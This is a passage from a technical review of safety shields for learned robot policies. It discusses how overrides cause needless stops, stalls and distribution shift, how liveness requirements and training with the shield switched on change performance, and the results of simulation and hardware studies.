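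Bajrami, Nataraj and colleagues (2026), in *Data-Driven Configuration of Protective Separation Zones in Collaborative Robot Cells*, weigh these stops against the cost of running slowly. A large zone lets the arm move fast, because it has more room to brake, but people who are only walking past keep triggering it. A small zone causes fewer stops but requires a lower speed. They record where people walk over several shifts, then replay the recordings against each possible zone and count the stops it would have caused. The recommended zone has the lowest value of

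(cost of a stop × stop rate) + (cost of slow running × share of speed lost)

In one cell, the method recommended reducing the safety distance from 1.744 m to 1.435 m. Productivity rose by 9% on average across two production cells. That figure doesn't separate the time saved by avoiding stops from the effect of changes in speed, and confidentiality agreements kept the team from publishing the full data.

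*Learning-augmented robotic automation for real-world manufacturing* (2026) estimates the time lost to stops alone. Its 3D safety monitor added 9% to total production time compared with running without interventions. A simpler rule, which stopped the robot whenever a sensor detected anything within 20 cm of the table, added 23%. If both rules protect people equally well, the extra 14 percentage points come from the simpler rule's needless stops.

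### Would the run have changed anyway?

Comparing runs with and without interventions can mislead, because a learned policy may succeed on one attempt and fail on the next. In *One Policy for 100 Household Tasks* (2026), a monitor could call in a second AI model when the robot's policy got stuck. On one task, two monitored runs scored 0.67, compared with 0.17 for the policy alone. But the second model never took over in one of those runs, so intervention can't explain that run's result.

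Sheng, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Does a Learned Corrector Beat a Simple Retreat?*, measured this effect by running the policy again from the same start. In a simulated hammering task, their intervention turned 63.5% of failures into successes. Running the policy again without the intervention turned 43.2% into successes, so about two thirds of the apparent rescues would probably have happened anyway.

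The same check changed how harmful the intervention appeared. Of the runs that succeeded without help, 36.8% failed when the policy ran again without the intervention, and 29.1% failed with it. Without this control, ordinary bad luck would have looked like serious harm from the intervention. On a physical robot, researchers can apply the control by repeating the run from the same intended setup.

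Sheng and colleagues also found that suppressing false alarms can backfire. Cancelling an alarm in a run that would fail gives up a 63.5% chance of rescue, while cancelling one in a run that would succeed avoids a 29.1% chance of spoiling it. Cancelling therefore helps only if more than 68.6% of the cancelled alarms are false (63.5 / (63.5 + 29.1)). With their best classifier, 63.3% were. A shield designer faces the same trade-off when removing overrides that look needless.

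### Random alarms as a control

A rate-matched random alarm goes off as often as the real monitor but at random times. Comparing the two separates the benefit of good timing from the effect of intervening at all. *BLUE* (2026) uses the same control for a driving model that sometimes writes out its reasoning before acting, with a random gate that triggers the writing equally often.

In *RESCUE*, real monitors beat the random alarm in 5 of 15 comparisons. A decoy, the gripper monitor with its score inverted, also beat it on all four test sets, so beating random alarms is not enough to show that a monitor is useful. A study also needs a comparison with never intervening. A timer is another simple control. In *RESCUE*, stopping every OpenVLA-OFT run still going at step 168 did much better than using the gripper monitor, though it showed no gain over never intervening.

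A simulation study of a shield could record the number and length of overrides in each episode, then rerun the policy with the same number of equally long overrides at random times, using the same fallback. If the fallback is braking, random overrides may also reduce collisions because the robot covers less ground. If the real shield prevents no more collisions than random overrides do, its method of detecting danger adds no protection against collisions.

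On hardware, researchers could leave the shield on and add extra overrides at random moments when it accepts the policy's action and the fallback is safe. Replacing the shield with random braking would let dangerous actions through. Sheng and colleagues warn that a badly timed retreat on a physical robot could cause a collision, so the fallback needs its own check. If runs average 60 seconds without extra overrides and 70 seconds with five extra half-second brakes, each one adds about two seconds to the run, four times the length of the brake.

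Adding extra overrides on purpose shows how much a needless one hurts the robot's performance, without anyone having to label the shield's own overrides. The extra overrides should happen where the shield usually intervenes, because braking in the middle of an empty floor may have almost no effect, while braking halfway through a doorway or a grasp could make the robot start over.

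## When does a shield stall the task?

A low success rate doesn't show how a shielded robot failed. Even if it never hit anything, it may have stood still, moved back and forth without getting closer to its goal, or made steady progress but run out of time. These failures have different causes, so a fix for one may not help with another.

### Standing still

A shield can stall the task when its fallback is braking and the robot's policy always gives the same output for the same input. If a cardboard box blocks the way, the shield overrides the command to drive on, and the robot brakes to a stop. The camera then shows the same picture at every step, so the policy keeps outputting the same command and the shield keeps overriding it. The robot stays there until someone moves the box or time runs out.

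Randomness in the policy can break this loop. If the policy has a 1% chance at each step of proposing a turn that the shield accepts, and there are ten steps per second, the robot waits ten seconds on average. Its chance of still being stuck after a minute is about 0.2%. If the chance per step is only 0.1%, the robot is still stuck after a minute in 55% of cases.

A projecting shield can also bring a robot to a halt. It removes only the part of the motion that leads into the obstacle, so the robot usually slides along the edge. But if the policy steers straight at the obstacle, no motion is left. Mestres, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Control Barrier Function-Based Safety Filters*, call such a point an undesired equilibrium. For a robot that can move in any direction, their condition for a point x becomes

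h(x) = 0 and v(x) = δ∇h(x), with δ < 0

Here h is the barrier function, v is the velocity the policy commands, and ∇h points directly away from the obstacle. At a stall point, the robot is at the edge of the safe region and the policy is driving it straight toward the obstacle. Changing how strictly the filter limits the robot's approach doesn't move or remove these points.

A point where the robot stalls does more harm if it is stable, meaning that the robot returns to it after a small push. If the goal is directly behind a round pillar, a robot that always steers towards the goal can get stuck at one point on the pillar, but a small push sends it round the side. If the obstacle is a long flat cabinet, the robot slides along it to the point opposite the goal and stops there. It slides back after a push, so a whole region of starting positions leads to the same stall.

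Mestres and colleagues prove that for robots moving in a plane, an obstacle of limited size always creates at least one undesired equilibrium, though designers can still try to keep any such equilibrium from being stable. In a simulation with a circular obstacle, *Safe Policy Optimization via Control Barrier Function-based Safety Filters* (2026) began with a controller that left the robot stuck when it started anywhere in a certain region. After training with the filter in place, the robot reached its goal from every starting point shown.

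### Moving without getting anywhere

Braking never moves a robot backwards, so the robot can oscillate only if something else undoes its progress. For example, a recovery routine might back it up 30 cm after two seconds at a standstill. The policy then drives at the same box again, the shield stops the robot again, and the cycle repeats.

A task could also stall while the fallback keeps the robot moving. The filter that Tabbara and colleagues tested on simulated robot arms replaces a refused action with the closest acceptable one from a random sample. If the policy keeps proposing the same refused motion, the arm could jitter in front of an obstacle without getting past it.

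Barrier filters can also send a robot around a closed loop forever, even if its policy would always reach the goal without the filter. Mestres and colleagues show that suitable filter settings rule out such loops for motion in a plane, although the robot can still get stuck at a point. *Dynamical Properties of Safety Filters for Linear Systems* (2026) also gives conditions under which a filtered system keeps moving further from its goal.

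A simple stall test can miss all of this. In *A Dynamic Safety Shield for Safe and Efficient Reinforcement Learning*, Dawood, Shokry and Bennewitz (2024) end a simulated episode if the robot hasn't moved for 30 consecutive steps, or six seconds at their control rate. A robot that backs up every two seconds would never trigger this rule.

### Too slow for the time limit

Suppose a robot drives a 40 m course at 1 m/s with a time limit of 60 seconds. The shield occasionally misclassifies a shadow as an obstacle and blocks the policy's command. The policy repeats the command, and the shield lets it through once the shadow has moved, but each stop adds two seconds. With nine stops, the robot finishes in 58 seconds and the run counts as a success, but with eleven it times out 2 m from the goal.

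*Winning a Won Game* gives an example from simulated car racing, with 1,000 races per shield. A shield designed only to avoid collisions left the car stuck behind a slower one. The car finished 98.2% of these races without a collision, but it took 111.4 seconds on average to complete two laps and overtook once per race. With the study's own shield, which is also designed to keep overtaking possible, it finished 98.0% of races without a collision, averaged 97.4 seconds, and overtook 9.6 times per race. Judging by the spread of the times, most races with the first shield would have timed out under a 105-second limit, but very few with the second.

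Evaluators can tell the three kinds of failure apart if the log records how far the robot drove and how much progress it made over, say, the last 20 seconds. A robot that stands still covers almost no distance and makes no progress, an oscillating one covers some distance but makes no progress, and a slow one covers some distance and makes some progress. Progress has to be measured along the route, because a robot going round a wall may temporarily move away from its goal.

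Showing that the shield caused a stall also requires runs without it, since policies can stall by themselves. *TASC* (2026), a study of robot navigation among virtual pedestrians, retrained eight policies. All eight navigated normally with one or more pedestrians, but six stood still when there were none.

### Safety and liveness

A safety requirement is that something bad never happens, such as the robot hitting the box. A liveness requirement is that something good eventually happens, such as the robot reaching the loading dock.

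A recording of a collision can prove that a robot broke a safety requirement, but no recording can prove that it broke a liveness requirement, such as eventually reaching the dock, because the robot might have reached it a minute after the recording ended. This is why a shield built only for safety may let the robot wait forever. Standing in front of the box for one more step is always safe, so the shield never has a reason to refuse it.

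A deadline gives the shield a reason to override the policy. If the robot has to reach the dock within 60 seconds, the shield can calculate the latest time the robot can set off. *Filtering for Liveness* (van Wijk, Ong and colleagues, 2026) applies this idea to robots that must return to a certain region at regular intervals. Its filter leaves the policy in control as long as the robot can still get back in time, then hands over to a backup controller.

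In their example, a drone flies along a line with a top speed of 1. It can determine its position only in certain stretches, which are π long and separated by gaps of the same length. The goal is in the third stretch. A standard barrier filter that keeps the drone where it can determine its position would never let it leave the first stretch. If the rule only requires returning to one of the stretches within π units of time, the drone can cross each gap at full speed and reach the goal.

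### Visiting a region by accident

*Follow the STARs* (Anand, Nayak and colleagues, 2025) enforces liveness without a fixed deadline. Its shield works with policies that choose each action with some probability. The shield first solves a game, much like the one for the grid shield, to find which actions are unsafe and which lead towards the required region. It sets the probability of unsafe actions to zero. Each time the robot could move towards the region but doesn't, a counter c goes up by one, and the shield adds γ × c to the probability of the action that leads there. It then rescales the probabilities so that they sum to 1. When the robot takes an action that leads towards the region, the counter returns to zero.

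Suppose γ is 0.1 and a policy waits with a probability of 99% and moves towards the region with a probability of 1%. After ten missed chances, moving has a weight of 0.01 + 10 × 0.1 = 1.01 and waiting has 0.99, so the robot moves with a probability of about 50%. The shield also removes any action whose probability falls to a set threshold, so waiting becomes impossible after a limited number of misses. An operator can change γ during a run, for example by raising it when the battery is low.

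The experiments tested the shield in a simulated factory, using 383 randomly generated grids with 5 to 13 cells per side. The robot's policy was trained only to collect rewards, while the shield had to make it keep returning to a required region. Each run lasted 100,000 steps. The baseline was a naive shield that just gave every action some chance of being chosen.

In a grid where the robot can get from any cell to any other, the naive shield satisfies the liveness requirement because a robot that sometimes moves at random will visit every cell again and again. But with this shield, the robot wandered aimlessly and reached the required region only by accident. With STARs, it visited the region much more often while earning a similar reward. With the naive shield, it visited very rarely even when it gave up more reward. A robot can therefore satisfy a liveness requirement without working at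 a useful pace, which is a reason to report how often or how soon it reaches its goal.

Raising γ made visits more frequent but lowered the average reward, especially when the required region was far from the cells with rewards. The method also needs a map of which actions can lead to which states.

Anand and colleagues also used a simulated lunar lander with a policy that touched down safely but often missed the landing pad. A safety shield can prevent crashes but does not require the lander to reach the pad, so they added a liveness requirement to land there. They provide recordings of this experiment but no success rates.

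### A quadruped that stays safe by rarely jumping

*Winning a Won Game* tested three shields on a simulated Unitree Go2 that had to jump a gap. All three were paired with the same policy, which only walks towards the far side, so the jump had to come from the shield's corrections. The avoid-only shield just prevents failures such as falls. The reach-avoid shield also requires the robot to reach the far side, and the study's own shield adds the requirement that it stay safe after landing.

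The study reports three rates, each from 1,000 simulated episodes in which forces of up to 30 N pushed the robot. An episode is safe if the robot avoids failure, and it counts as a crossing if the robot reaches the far side, even if it then falls. Success requires a crossing, a safe landing and no failure afterwards. Since every success is also safe, subtracting the success rate from the safe rate gives the share of episodes in which the robot neither failed nor finished:

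| Shield | Safe | Crossed | Success | Safe without success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Avoid-only | 85.6% | 0.8% | 0.7% | **84.9%** |
| Reach-avoid | 63.4% | 87.4% | 63.3% | **0.1%** |
| The study's own | 86.9% | 89.7% | 86.9% | **0.0%** |

The avoid-only shield had almost as high a safe rate as the study's own shield, but its success rate shows that it was useless for this task. The rates have to be read together to see that the robot stayed safe with the avoid-only shield by rarely jumping, whereas with the reach-avoid shield it usually jumped but often fell.

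In theory, the study's own shield keeps the robot in states from which it can still complete the jump safely. This is weaker than a liveness guarantee, because a robot that waited at the edge forever would also satisfy it. The robot never did this in the simulated episodes.

The hardware evidence is a single pictured demonstration, in which a physical Go2 with the study's own shield crosses the gap and lands safely. The study doesn't report how many hardware trials were run, and it shows the other two shields only in simulation. The demonstration therefore can't be used to estimate how often a physical robot would stall.

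### When the shield stops the robot for good

Some fallbacks end the task on purpose. In one experiment by Cao and colleagues, an alarm set a robot arm's motion command to zero, and the brakes held the arm for the rest of the run. The alarm goes off when enough evidence has built up that a learned barrier function no longer fits the way the arm is moving, not when a collision is predicted.

The whole experiment ran in a simulator, including the brakes. Each run lasted up to 300 steps, or 15 seconds. Most of the runs that the stop changed ended with the arm locked and the task unfinished. Cao and colleagues tried three alarm settings on the same 180 runs with injected faults:

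| Setting | Left the workspace | Completed the task | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| No stop | 83 | 12 | 85 |
| Late alarm | 65 | 12 | 103 |
| Standard alarm | 40 | 10 | 130 |
| Early alarm | 19 | 10 | 151 |

Some of these stops were needless. In 30 of the runs, the fault was a constant 10 N push on the arm's hand. Without the stop, the arm never left the workspace in these 30 runs and completed 12 tasks. With the early alarm, it stopped in 15 of them and completed 10 tasks. Both conditions used the same starting positions and random seeds, so 13 of the 15 stopped runs would have failed anyway. Counting needless stops alone would therefore overstate how many tasks they prevented.

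To restore the tasks that the faults had ruined, Cao and colleagues corrected the policy's commands using data from a few extra runs with each fault. Changing the alarm setting could not restore them. With the corrected commands, the arm completed 101 of the 180 tasks and left the workspace once.

### Reporting stalls beside collisions

Splitting episodes into collisions, safe successes and everything else can reveal stalls that other figures hide. *Multi-Link Safety Filtering for VLA Policies Around Moving Hazards* reports the first two for its own shield and two others, OSCBF and AEGIS, all in simulation. If collisions are the only safety violations, the remaining share follows by subtraction:

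| Shield | Collision | Safe success | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 65.62% | 29.35% | 5.03% |
| OSCBF | 48.96% | 41.88% | 9.16% |
| AEGIS | 35.74% | 44.90% | 19.36% |
| The study's own | 27.27% | 50.43% | 22.30% |

The fewer collisions a shield allowed, the more episodes ended with neither a collision nor a success. With the study's own shield, failures without a collision replaced many of the failures with one. That is usually an improvement, but in more than a fifth of its tasks the robot hits nothing and still fails to finish. Some of these failures may not be stalls, since an arm can also drop an object or put it in the wrong place.

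A low timeout rate doesn't always mean that a robot is performing well. In *TASC*, the robot rarely timed out but collided in 17.4% of episodes with ten pedestrians. The study suggests that both results came from the same incentives. Training penalized a timeout as heavily as a collision, and the virtual pedestrians walked into the robot even when it had stopped, so waiting rarely helped. Among real people, a temporary stop would be safer than a collision.

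Average completion time can hide stalls if a study counts only the runs that finished. Suppose one shield lets a robot finish all ten runs in 50 seconds each. With another, the robot finishes five easy runs in 40 seconds each and stalls in the other five until a 120-second limit. The second shield looks faster, averaging 40 seconds instead of 50. Dividing the total time, including stalled runs, by the number of completed tasks gives 50 seconds for the first shield and 160 for the second.

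Dawood and colleagues trained a simulated wheeled robot to drive among pillars and L-shaped walls. One of their measures is the ratio of goals reached to collisions, with zero collisions counted as one to avoid dividing by zero. They also plotted goals and collisions separately, and these plots show that the robot never collided with a fixed predictive shield, but in the two harder environments it reached fewer goals than with any of the other four methods. They don't report how many episodes ended because the robot was stuck, and they give no failure rates for their demonstration on a physical robot.

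The ratio alone can rank shields in the wrong order. Suppose three shields each complete 100 episodes with one goal per episode:

| Shield | Goals | Collisions | Stalls | Goals per collision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90 | 3 | 7 | 30 |
| B | 40 | 1 | 59 | 40 |
| C | 40 | 0 | 60 | 40 |

Shields B and C both score higher than shield A, although each stalls the robot in more than half of its episodes. When there are no collisions, the ratio also depends on the number of episodes in the test. Over 1,000 episodes with the same rates, shield A would still score 30, but shield C would score 400 despite stalling the robot in 600 episodes.

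## How do overrides change the learned policy's performance?

An override reduces the robot's progress at the step where it happens. If a shield brakes a robot arm for half a second, the arm reaches its target at least half a second later. An override can also leave the robot in a state that was not in the policy's training data, and the policy may then choose worse actions until the robot returns to states like those in the data.

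The second effect is a particular problem for policies that learn by imitating human demonstrations. Suppose every demonstration moves the gripper straight to a block. If the shield pushes the gripper 10 cm to one side, the wrist camera shows a view that appeared in none of the demonstrations, and the policy's next action may be useless. Researchers call such a state out-of-distribution. A distribution shift is the mismatch between the states in the training data and the states the robot meets in use.

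A few overrides can greatly reduce the policy's success rate this way. Suppose a policy has a 0.1% chance of ruining the task at each step in a familiar state and a 2% chance in an unfamiliar one. Over 200 familiar steps, it succeeds 82% of the time. If five overrides push the robot off course and it spends 30 of the 200 steps in unfamiliar states, its success rate drops to 46%, although the shield changes only 2.5% of its actions.

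### Braking along the path or swerving off it

*From Demonstrations to Safe Deployment* (Römer, Balletshofer et al., 2025) compares two shields that differ in this respect. The nominal policies turn random noise into a short sequence of actions, called a chunk. Most are diffusion policies, and one is SmolVLA, a small vision-language-action model.

The first shield, a barrier filter, changes the arm's motion to avoid a person's hand when it comes close, which can push the arm off its planned path. The second, a path-consistent filter called PACS, keeps the arm on the path and changes only its speed.

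PACS first computes the fastest smooth motion through the positions in the chunk. Then, up to 1,000 times a second, it checks the next small piece of that motion followed by a full stop along the same path. It compares the space the arm would occupy with everywhere the person could be by then. If the check fails, the arm carries out the last stop that passed the check.

Slowing the arm could produce a state unfamiliar to the policy if it could observe the arm's speed. On the real arm, Römer and colleagues therefore gave the policies camera images and joint angles but no speeds.

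They ran each combination of task and policy 30 times on a real Franka FR3 arm:

| Real arm: task and policy | Success without filter | Success with PACS | Time in violation without filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sorting blocks beside a person, diffusion policy | 77% | 80% | 67% |
| Taking blocks from a hand, diffusion policy | 100% | 97% | 32% |
| Taking blocks from a hand, SmolVLA | 77% | 80% | 41% |
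| Feeding, diffusion policy | 63% | 63% | 85% |
| **Average** | 79% | 80% | 56% |

No success rate changed by more than one run in 30. With PACS there were no safety violations, while every run without it had at least one, so safe success without PACS was 0%. A violation means that the arm could have touched the person with more energy than the safety rule allows, so a run can have one without the arm hitting anyone. In the sorting task, the rule allowed no contact energy.

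Römer and colleagues compared the two shields on the real arm only in the sorting task, where the success rate was 80% with PACS and 43% with the barrier filter. The recorded gripper paths support distribution shift as the explanation. The barrier filter often pushed the arm outside the region the demonstrations covered, and the policy struggled to recover, usually taking a few seconds when it did.

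The gap was larger in simulation, where a ball moved around the table during three tasks. Average success was 4% with the barrier filter and 69% or 72% with PACS, depending on the safety rule. Römer and colleagues also report an overall advantage of 51% for PACS. That figure matches the average of a 65-point gap in simulation and the 37-point gap on the real arm, so it is in percentage points and covers both settings.

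The barrier filter scored 0% on two of the three simulated tasks, though this may reflect this particular filter more than barrier filters in general. By contrast, the shield for vision-language-action policies around moving hazards barely lowered task success in simulation.

The simulated results also show why the comparison without a shield should use the same controller as the shielded runs. With its original controller, the policy succeeded in 91% of runs. PACS needs a controller that works with joint angles, and switching to it lowered success to 70% before the filter had overridden anything. Comparing PACS with the original controller would have made the overrides appear to lower success by about 20 points more than they did.

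Overrides that keep the robot on its path still slow it down. On the real arm, successful sorting runs with PACS took an average of 32.6 seconds with a person present and 21.7 seconds without one. Braking probably explains only part of the difference, because the blocks always started in the same places in the runs without a person.

### When the path itself is blocked

Braking along the path works if the person blocking it moves away, but the arm stalls if someone leaves a box in the way. Römer and colleagues leave such obstacles to future work.

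Huang, Chang and colleagues (2026), in *Intervention-Robust VLA*, let a barrier filter push the arm off its path and train the policy to continue the task from there. They replace some of the usual demonstrations with the same number that complete the task by other routes, such as curving to the left or right. Most of the extra work is in planning the demonstrations, since nobody has to run the policy or the shield while collecting them.

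They compare how often the robot visits each state in the demonstrations and in use, and add up the absolute differences to measure the mismatch. Suppose 90% of the steps in the usual demonstrations are on the direct path and 10% are beside it, while a shielded robot takes half its steps in each place. The mismatch is |0.9 − 0.5| + |0.1 − 0.5| = 0.8. In the new demonstrations, 40% of the steps are on the path and 60% are beside it, so the mismatch is 0.2.

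If a share β of the demonstrations is new, the mismatch of the mixture satisfies

mismatch of mixture ≤ (1 − β) × mismatch of old + β × mismatch of new

With β = 0.5, the limit in the example is 0.5. The mixture has 65% of its steps on the path and 35% beside it, so its actual mismatch is 0.3. Any share of new demonstrations helps, as long as they match the shielded robot's states better than the old ones do.

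Designers can't check that condition in advance, because the states a shielded robot visits depend on the policy they haven't trained yet. A smaller mismatch also doesn't guarantee a higher success rate, so designers have to test the method experimentally. On a real Franka Panda arm with obstacles on its usual path, Huang and colleagues raised the safe success rate from 0% for the nominal policies to as much as 90%. Their method also beat training on the usual demonstrations alone for both vision-language-action models they tested.

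### Training with the shield switched on

A policy that learns by trial and error can train with the shield running. It then learns from the results of the executed actions and can adapt to the shield. *FAITH* (2026) relies only on this training, with no safety term in the task reward.

Whether the policy learns to avoid overrides depends on how much they reduce its reward. Near the wall in the earlier example, a projecting shield reduces a proposed speed of 1 m/s to 0.4 m/s. The policy gets the same reward as if it had proposed 0.4 m/s, so the reward doesn't favor the lower proposal. If the shield brakes fully instead, each override delays the robot, and the policy can get more reward by slowing down earlier.

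Thumm, Pelat and Althoff (2023), in *Reducing Safety Interventions in Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning*, used a shield of the second kind on a simulated arm working near a person. The shield triggered a failsafe stop in up to 7.5% of the policy's steps at the beginning of training, and in 2.5% once the policy was trained.

Designers can also subtract a penalty from the reward for each override. Hamilton, Dunlap and colleagues (2022), in *Ablation Study of How Run Time Assurance Impacts the Training and Performance*, measured how much this changes the intervention rate. ("Run time assurance" is an aerospace term for shielding.) In one of their simulations, a spacecraft had to dock with another while obeying a speed limit that tightened as it approached. The shield switched to a backup controller when the spacecraft was about to break the limit. These are averages over ten trained policies,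 each tested 100 times with the shield on:

| Simulated docking, same shield | Steps per episode | Overrides per episode | Share of steps | Success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained with shield, no penalty | 349 | 242 | 69% | 85% |
| Trained with shield, penalty for overrides | 710 | 1.1 | 0.15% | 88% |

The penalty cut the intervention rate by a factor of more than 400 and doubled the length of episodes, although the shield was as strict as before. The likely reason is that the policies trained without the penalty flew as fast as the shield allowed, while those trained with it stayed well below the limit.

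A policy can therefore learn to be as cautious as the shield. The wall shield with the extra safety margins starts overriding the policy 37.5 cm earlier than necessary for a robot with good brakes. A policy trained with a penalty may learn to slow down before that point. The log would then show no overrides, but the robot would still never drive through those 37.5 cm at full speed.

The size of the penalty is hard to get right. In a simulated navigation task, Thumm and colleagues found that a penalty of 0.01 for each use of the shield made no difference, while a penalty of 0.1 made the policy avoid the shield above all else and perform the task badly.

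Thumm and colleagues therefore added a second check that runs before the shield. It tests whether the robot could carry out the whole proposed action and then stop safely. If not, it substitutes a random action that passes the test or moves the robot's target to a nearby safe point. In the simulated arm task, this cut failsafe stops from 2.5% of steps to about 0.25%, with little or no loss of performance. But substituting an action is also an override, so the total number of overrides may not have fallen. They also ran the policies on a physical Schunk arm, but present those runs only in a video.

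Designers can also leave the policy unchanged and train the shield around it. *Dexterous In-Hand Object Pose Reaching with Learned Safety Filters* (2026) does this for a robot hand. Its learned filter adds a correction to each action of a finished policy, and an adjustable weight determines how closely the corrected action must follow the original. The filter trains with weights between 0 and 2, so its designers can change the weight without retraining. They chose 0.5 for deployment after trying a range of weights in simulation.

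### The Crazyflie trials of 2024

In *Safety Filtering While Training*, Pizarro Bejarano, Brunke and Schoellig (2024) ran an early hardware test of training with a shield. They trained policies in simulation and then flew them on a real Crazyflie 2.0 drone. The policies had to follow a figure eight twice in 15 seconds, while a predictive safety filter kept the drone within 0.95 m of the centre in each direction.

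They changed the training in three ways. The filter checked every action, each episode started from a state in which the filter could keep the drone safe, and the policy paid a penalty for corrections:

reward = tracking reward − α × (correction size)²

The tracking reward is at most 1 per step. The actions were target tilt angles, so a correction of 0.1 radians lowers the reward by 0.001 with α = 0.1, 0.01 with α = 1 and 0.1 with α = 10.

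Two comparison policies trained without the filter. One had no safety penalty at all, and the other lost 1 point for every step outside the limits. All five policies flew with the filter on, five times each. The return is the total tracking reward without penalties, out of a possible 375, and the rate of change is the measure of jerky commands introduced earlier for chattering:

| Real Crazyflie: training | Return | Rate of change of the commands |
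|---|---|---|
| No filter, no penalty | 263.5 | 237.3 |
| No filter, penalty for violations | 311.7 | 143.8 |
| Filter, α = 0.1 | 314.2 | 234.8 |
| Filter, α = 1 | **316.1** | 199.9 |
| Filter, α = 10 | 305.5 | 154.0 |

With α = 10, the drone flew more smoothly than with α = 1 but received a lower reward. A strong penalty leads the policy to stay further from the limits than the task requires, so it follows the figure eight less closely.

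Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues report up to 20% higher return and up to 35% less change in the commands than the policy trained with no filter and no penalty, but the two maximums come from different settings. With α = 1, the return rose by 20%, but the rate of change fell by only 16%.

The policy trained without the filter but with a penalty for violations had a return only 1.4% below the best, and its flights were the smoothest of all. Much of the improvement on the real drone may therefore have come from teaching the policy about the limits, which doesn't require a shield. But training with the filter also reduced violations during training. With α = 1, the simulated drone was outside the limits in 6.3% of training steps, compared with 14.3% for the policy trained with only the penalty. This difference would matter much more if the training took place on a real drone.

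### Can a shield block too much during training?

*Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (2025) proves that a policy trained under a perfect shield, one that changes unsafe actions and leaves every safe action alone, can still reach the best performance possible within the safety rules. The best safe policy proposes only safe actions, so a perfect shield never changes them, and the policy earns as much with the shield as without it. The proof doesn't cover a shield that over-blocks, which may refuse actions that the best policy needs.

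Wu, Yang and colleagues (2026) extend the proof in *Turning Safety into Competence* to games between two robots that both commit to safe moves. They trained simulated Unitree Go2 quadrupeds to race past each other to a touchdown line, using the same learned filter in training and in play. A robot lost at once if it fell, left the field or caused a collision. Their policies won more often than those from eight other safe-learning methods. They also tested a physical robot against a human opponent, whose tactics were not part of the policy's training.

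A shield can still prevent learning in practice. Kim, Kothari and colleagues (2023), in *Transforming a Quadruped into a Guide Robot for the Visually Impaired*, built a shield that reduces the probability of unsafe actions by a suppression factor. A factor of 0 rules them out and a factor of 1 leaves them alone. They trained policies in simulation with different factors, then tested each one with unsafe actions ruled out completely:

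| Factor in training (simulation) | Collision-free episodes, ideal sensors | Collision-free episodes, noisy sensors |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (full suppression) | learning diverged | learning diverged |
| 0.1 | 96% | 68% |
| 0.5 | 84% | 84% |
| 0.9 | 88% | 64% |
| 1 (no shield in training) | 92% | 72% |
| No shield in training or testing | 32% | 52% |

With full suppression, the policies never learned the task. Kim and colleagues suggest that the policies couldn't explore enough. It is less clear which suppression factor works best, because some settings seem to differ by only one or two episodes. Every percentage is a multiple of four, which is what 25 episodes per setting would give.

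For the physical robot, a Unitree AlienGo with a rigid harness, they trained the policy with a factor of 0.5 and used full suppression during deployment. The robot led a blindfolded user along three indoor routes of 121 to 146 m without a collision. They report that the shield sometimes made the robot sidestep to protect the user, but not how often.

Policies can still learn under full suppression. Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues passed every training action through a safety filter and got good policies. The filter projected refused actions, so their drone could keep moving near its limits.

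### What happens when the shield comes off?

A policy that trains with a shield may come to depend on it. If the shield always corrects a mistake without penalizing the policy, the policy never learns to avoid that mistake. Running the trained policy without the shield tests this directly.

Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues did this in a separate drone simulation, with a maximum return of 250:

| Simulated drone: training | Return with filter | Return without filter |
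|---|---|---|
| No filter, no penalty | 200.2 | 222.1 |
| Filter, α = 0.1 | 212.6 | 11.2 |
| Filter, α = 1 | 214.1 | 31.2 |
| Filter, α = 10 | 210.7 | 210.7 |
| Filter, α = 100 | 202.4 | 202.3 |

The two policies with the highest returns depended almost completely on the filter. At α = 10, the average return was the same with and without the filter, but returns varied much more between flights when the filter was off (standard deviation 50, compared with 14). The policy trained without a filter had a return about 10% lower when the filter was on. Some of that loss was unavoidable because the path it had to follow extended slightly beyond the permitted area.

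All the policies broke the safety limits when they flew without the filter, although higher penalties led to fewer violations. A policy that earns the same return with and without a shield may therefore still need the shield.

Hamilton and colleagues trained 880 policies in simulation and tested each one with and without its shield. They conclude that policies "sometimes" come to depend on the shield, partly by chance, because policies trained in the same way with different random seeds could turn out differently. In one version of the docking task, policies trained without a penalty for overrides succeeded 92% of the time with the shield and 34% without it. In a three-dimensional version, policies trained with a penalty succeeded 89% of the time with the shield and 92% without it.

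A policy can depend on its shield even when its success rate is similar without it. Without their shield, the docking policies that had triggered 242 overrides per episode docked 83% of the time, compared with 85% with it, but they broke the speed limit in 155 of the 230 steps in an average episode. The policies that had been penalized for overrides broke it about once per episode.

Some designers want to remove the shield eventually because it is too conservative. Carr, Junges and colleagues (2022), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding under Partial Observability*, compared two ways of doing so in six simulated grid worlds. Their policies trained for 5,000 episodes, and the shield was fully active for the first 1,000. They then either switched it off at once or applied it with a probability that gradually fell to zero. An episode could have at most one violation:

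| Simulated grid worlds | Violations during training | Violations after training |
|---|---|---|
| No shield | 3,153 | 1,023 |
| Sudden switch-off | 1,867 | 502 |
| Gradual switch-off | 27 | 5 |
| Shield always on | 0 | 0 |

When the shield is switched off gradually, the policy occasionally carries out a forbidden action and loses reward for it, while the shield still prevents most of its mistakes. This worked far better than switching the shield off suddenly, but it was not perfectly safe. Carr and colleagues suggest removing the shield in cases where entering a forbidden state would be unfortunate but not critical to safety.

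*CBF-RL* (2025) trained policies in simulation with a barrier filter and a reward for staying away from danger, then ran them on a physical Unitree G1 humanoid with the filter removed. The robot avoided obstacles and climbed stairs. Without a filter, the intervention rate is zero by definition, but nothing stops the robot if the policy makes a mistake.

Switching off a shield to test whether the policy depends on it is safe only in simulation, unless a failure would do no harm. Römer and colleagues could test feeding on their real arm without a filter because the fork approached a printed face with a cut-out mouth. Gradually switching off the shield during training also belongs in simulation, since the policy has to make dangerous mistakes to learn from them.

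Researchers can partly measure how overrides affect performance on hardware without turning the shield off. If the shield changed nothing during a run, the robot would have done the same without it. So if the shield overrides the policy in eight of 50 runs, only those eight could have gone differently without the shield. Researchers need tests with the shield off to learn whether they would have.

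## What changes when a shield moves from simulation to hardware?

Designers usually choose a shield's settings in simulation, where they can compare thousands of runs. On a physical robot, the same settings can make the shield override the policy too early or too late. Kim and colleagues warn in their survey of robot arms that a policy may keep its success rate on hardware even though interventions trigger too late. Early overrides are easier to miss because they cause delays instead of accidents.

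### A shield that measures its model's error

In *One Filter to Deploy Them All* (December 2024), Lin, Peng and Bansal tested one shield with several walking policies on a Unitree Go1, a four-legged robot. They reported the shield's activity both in simulation and on the real robot.

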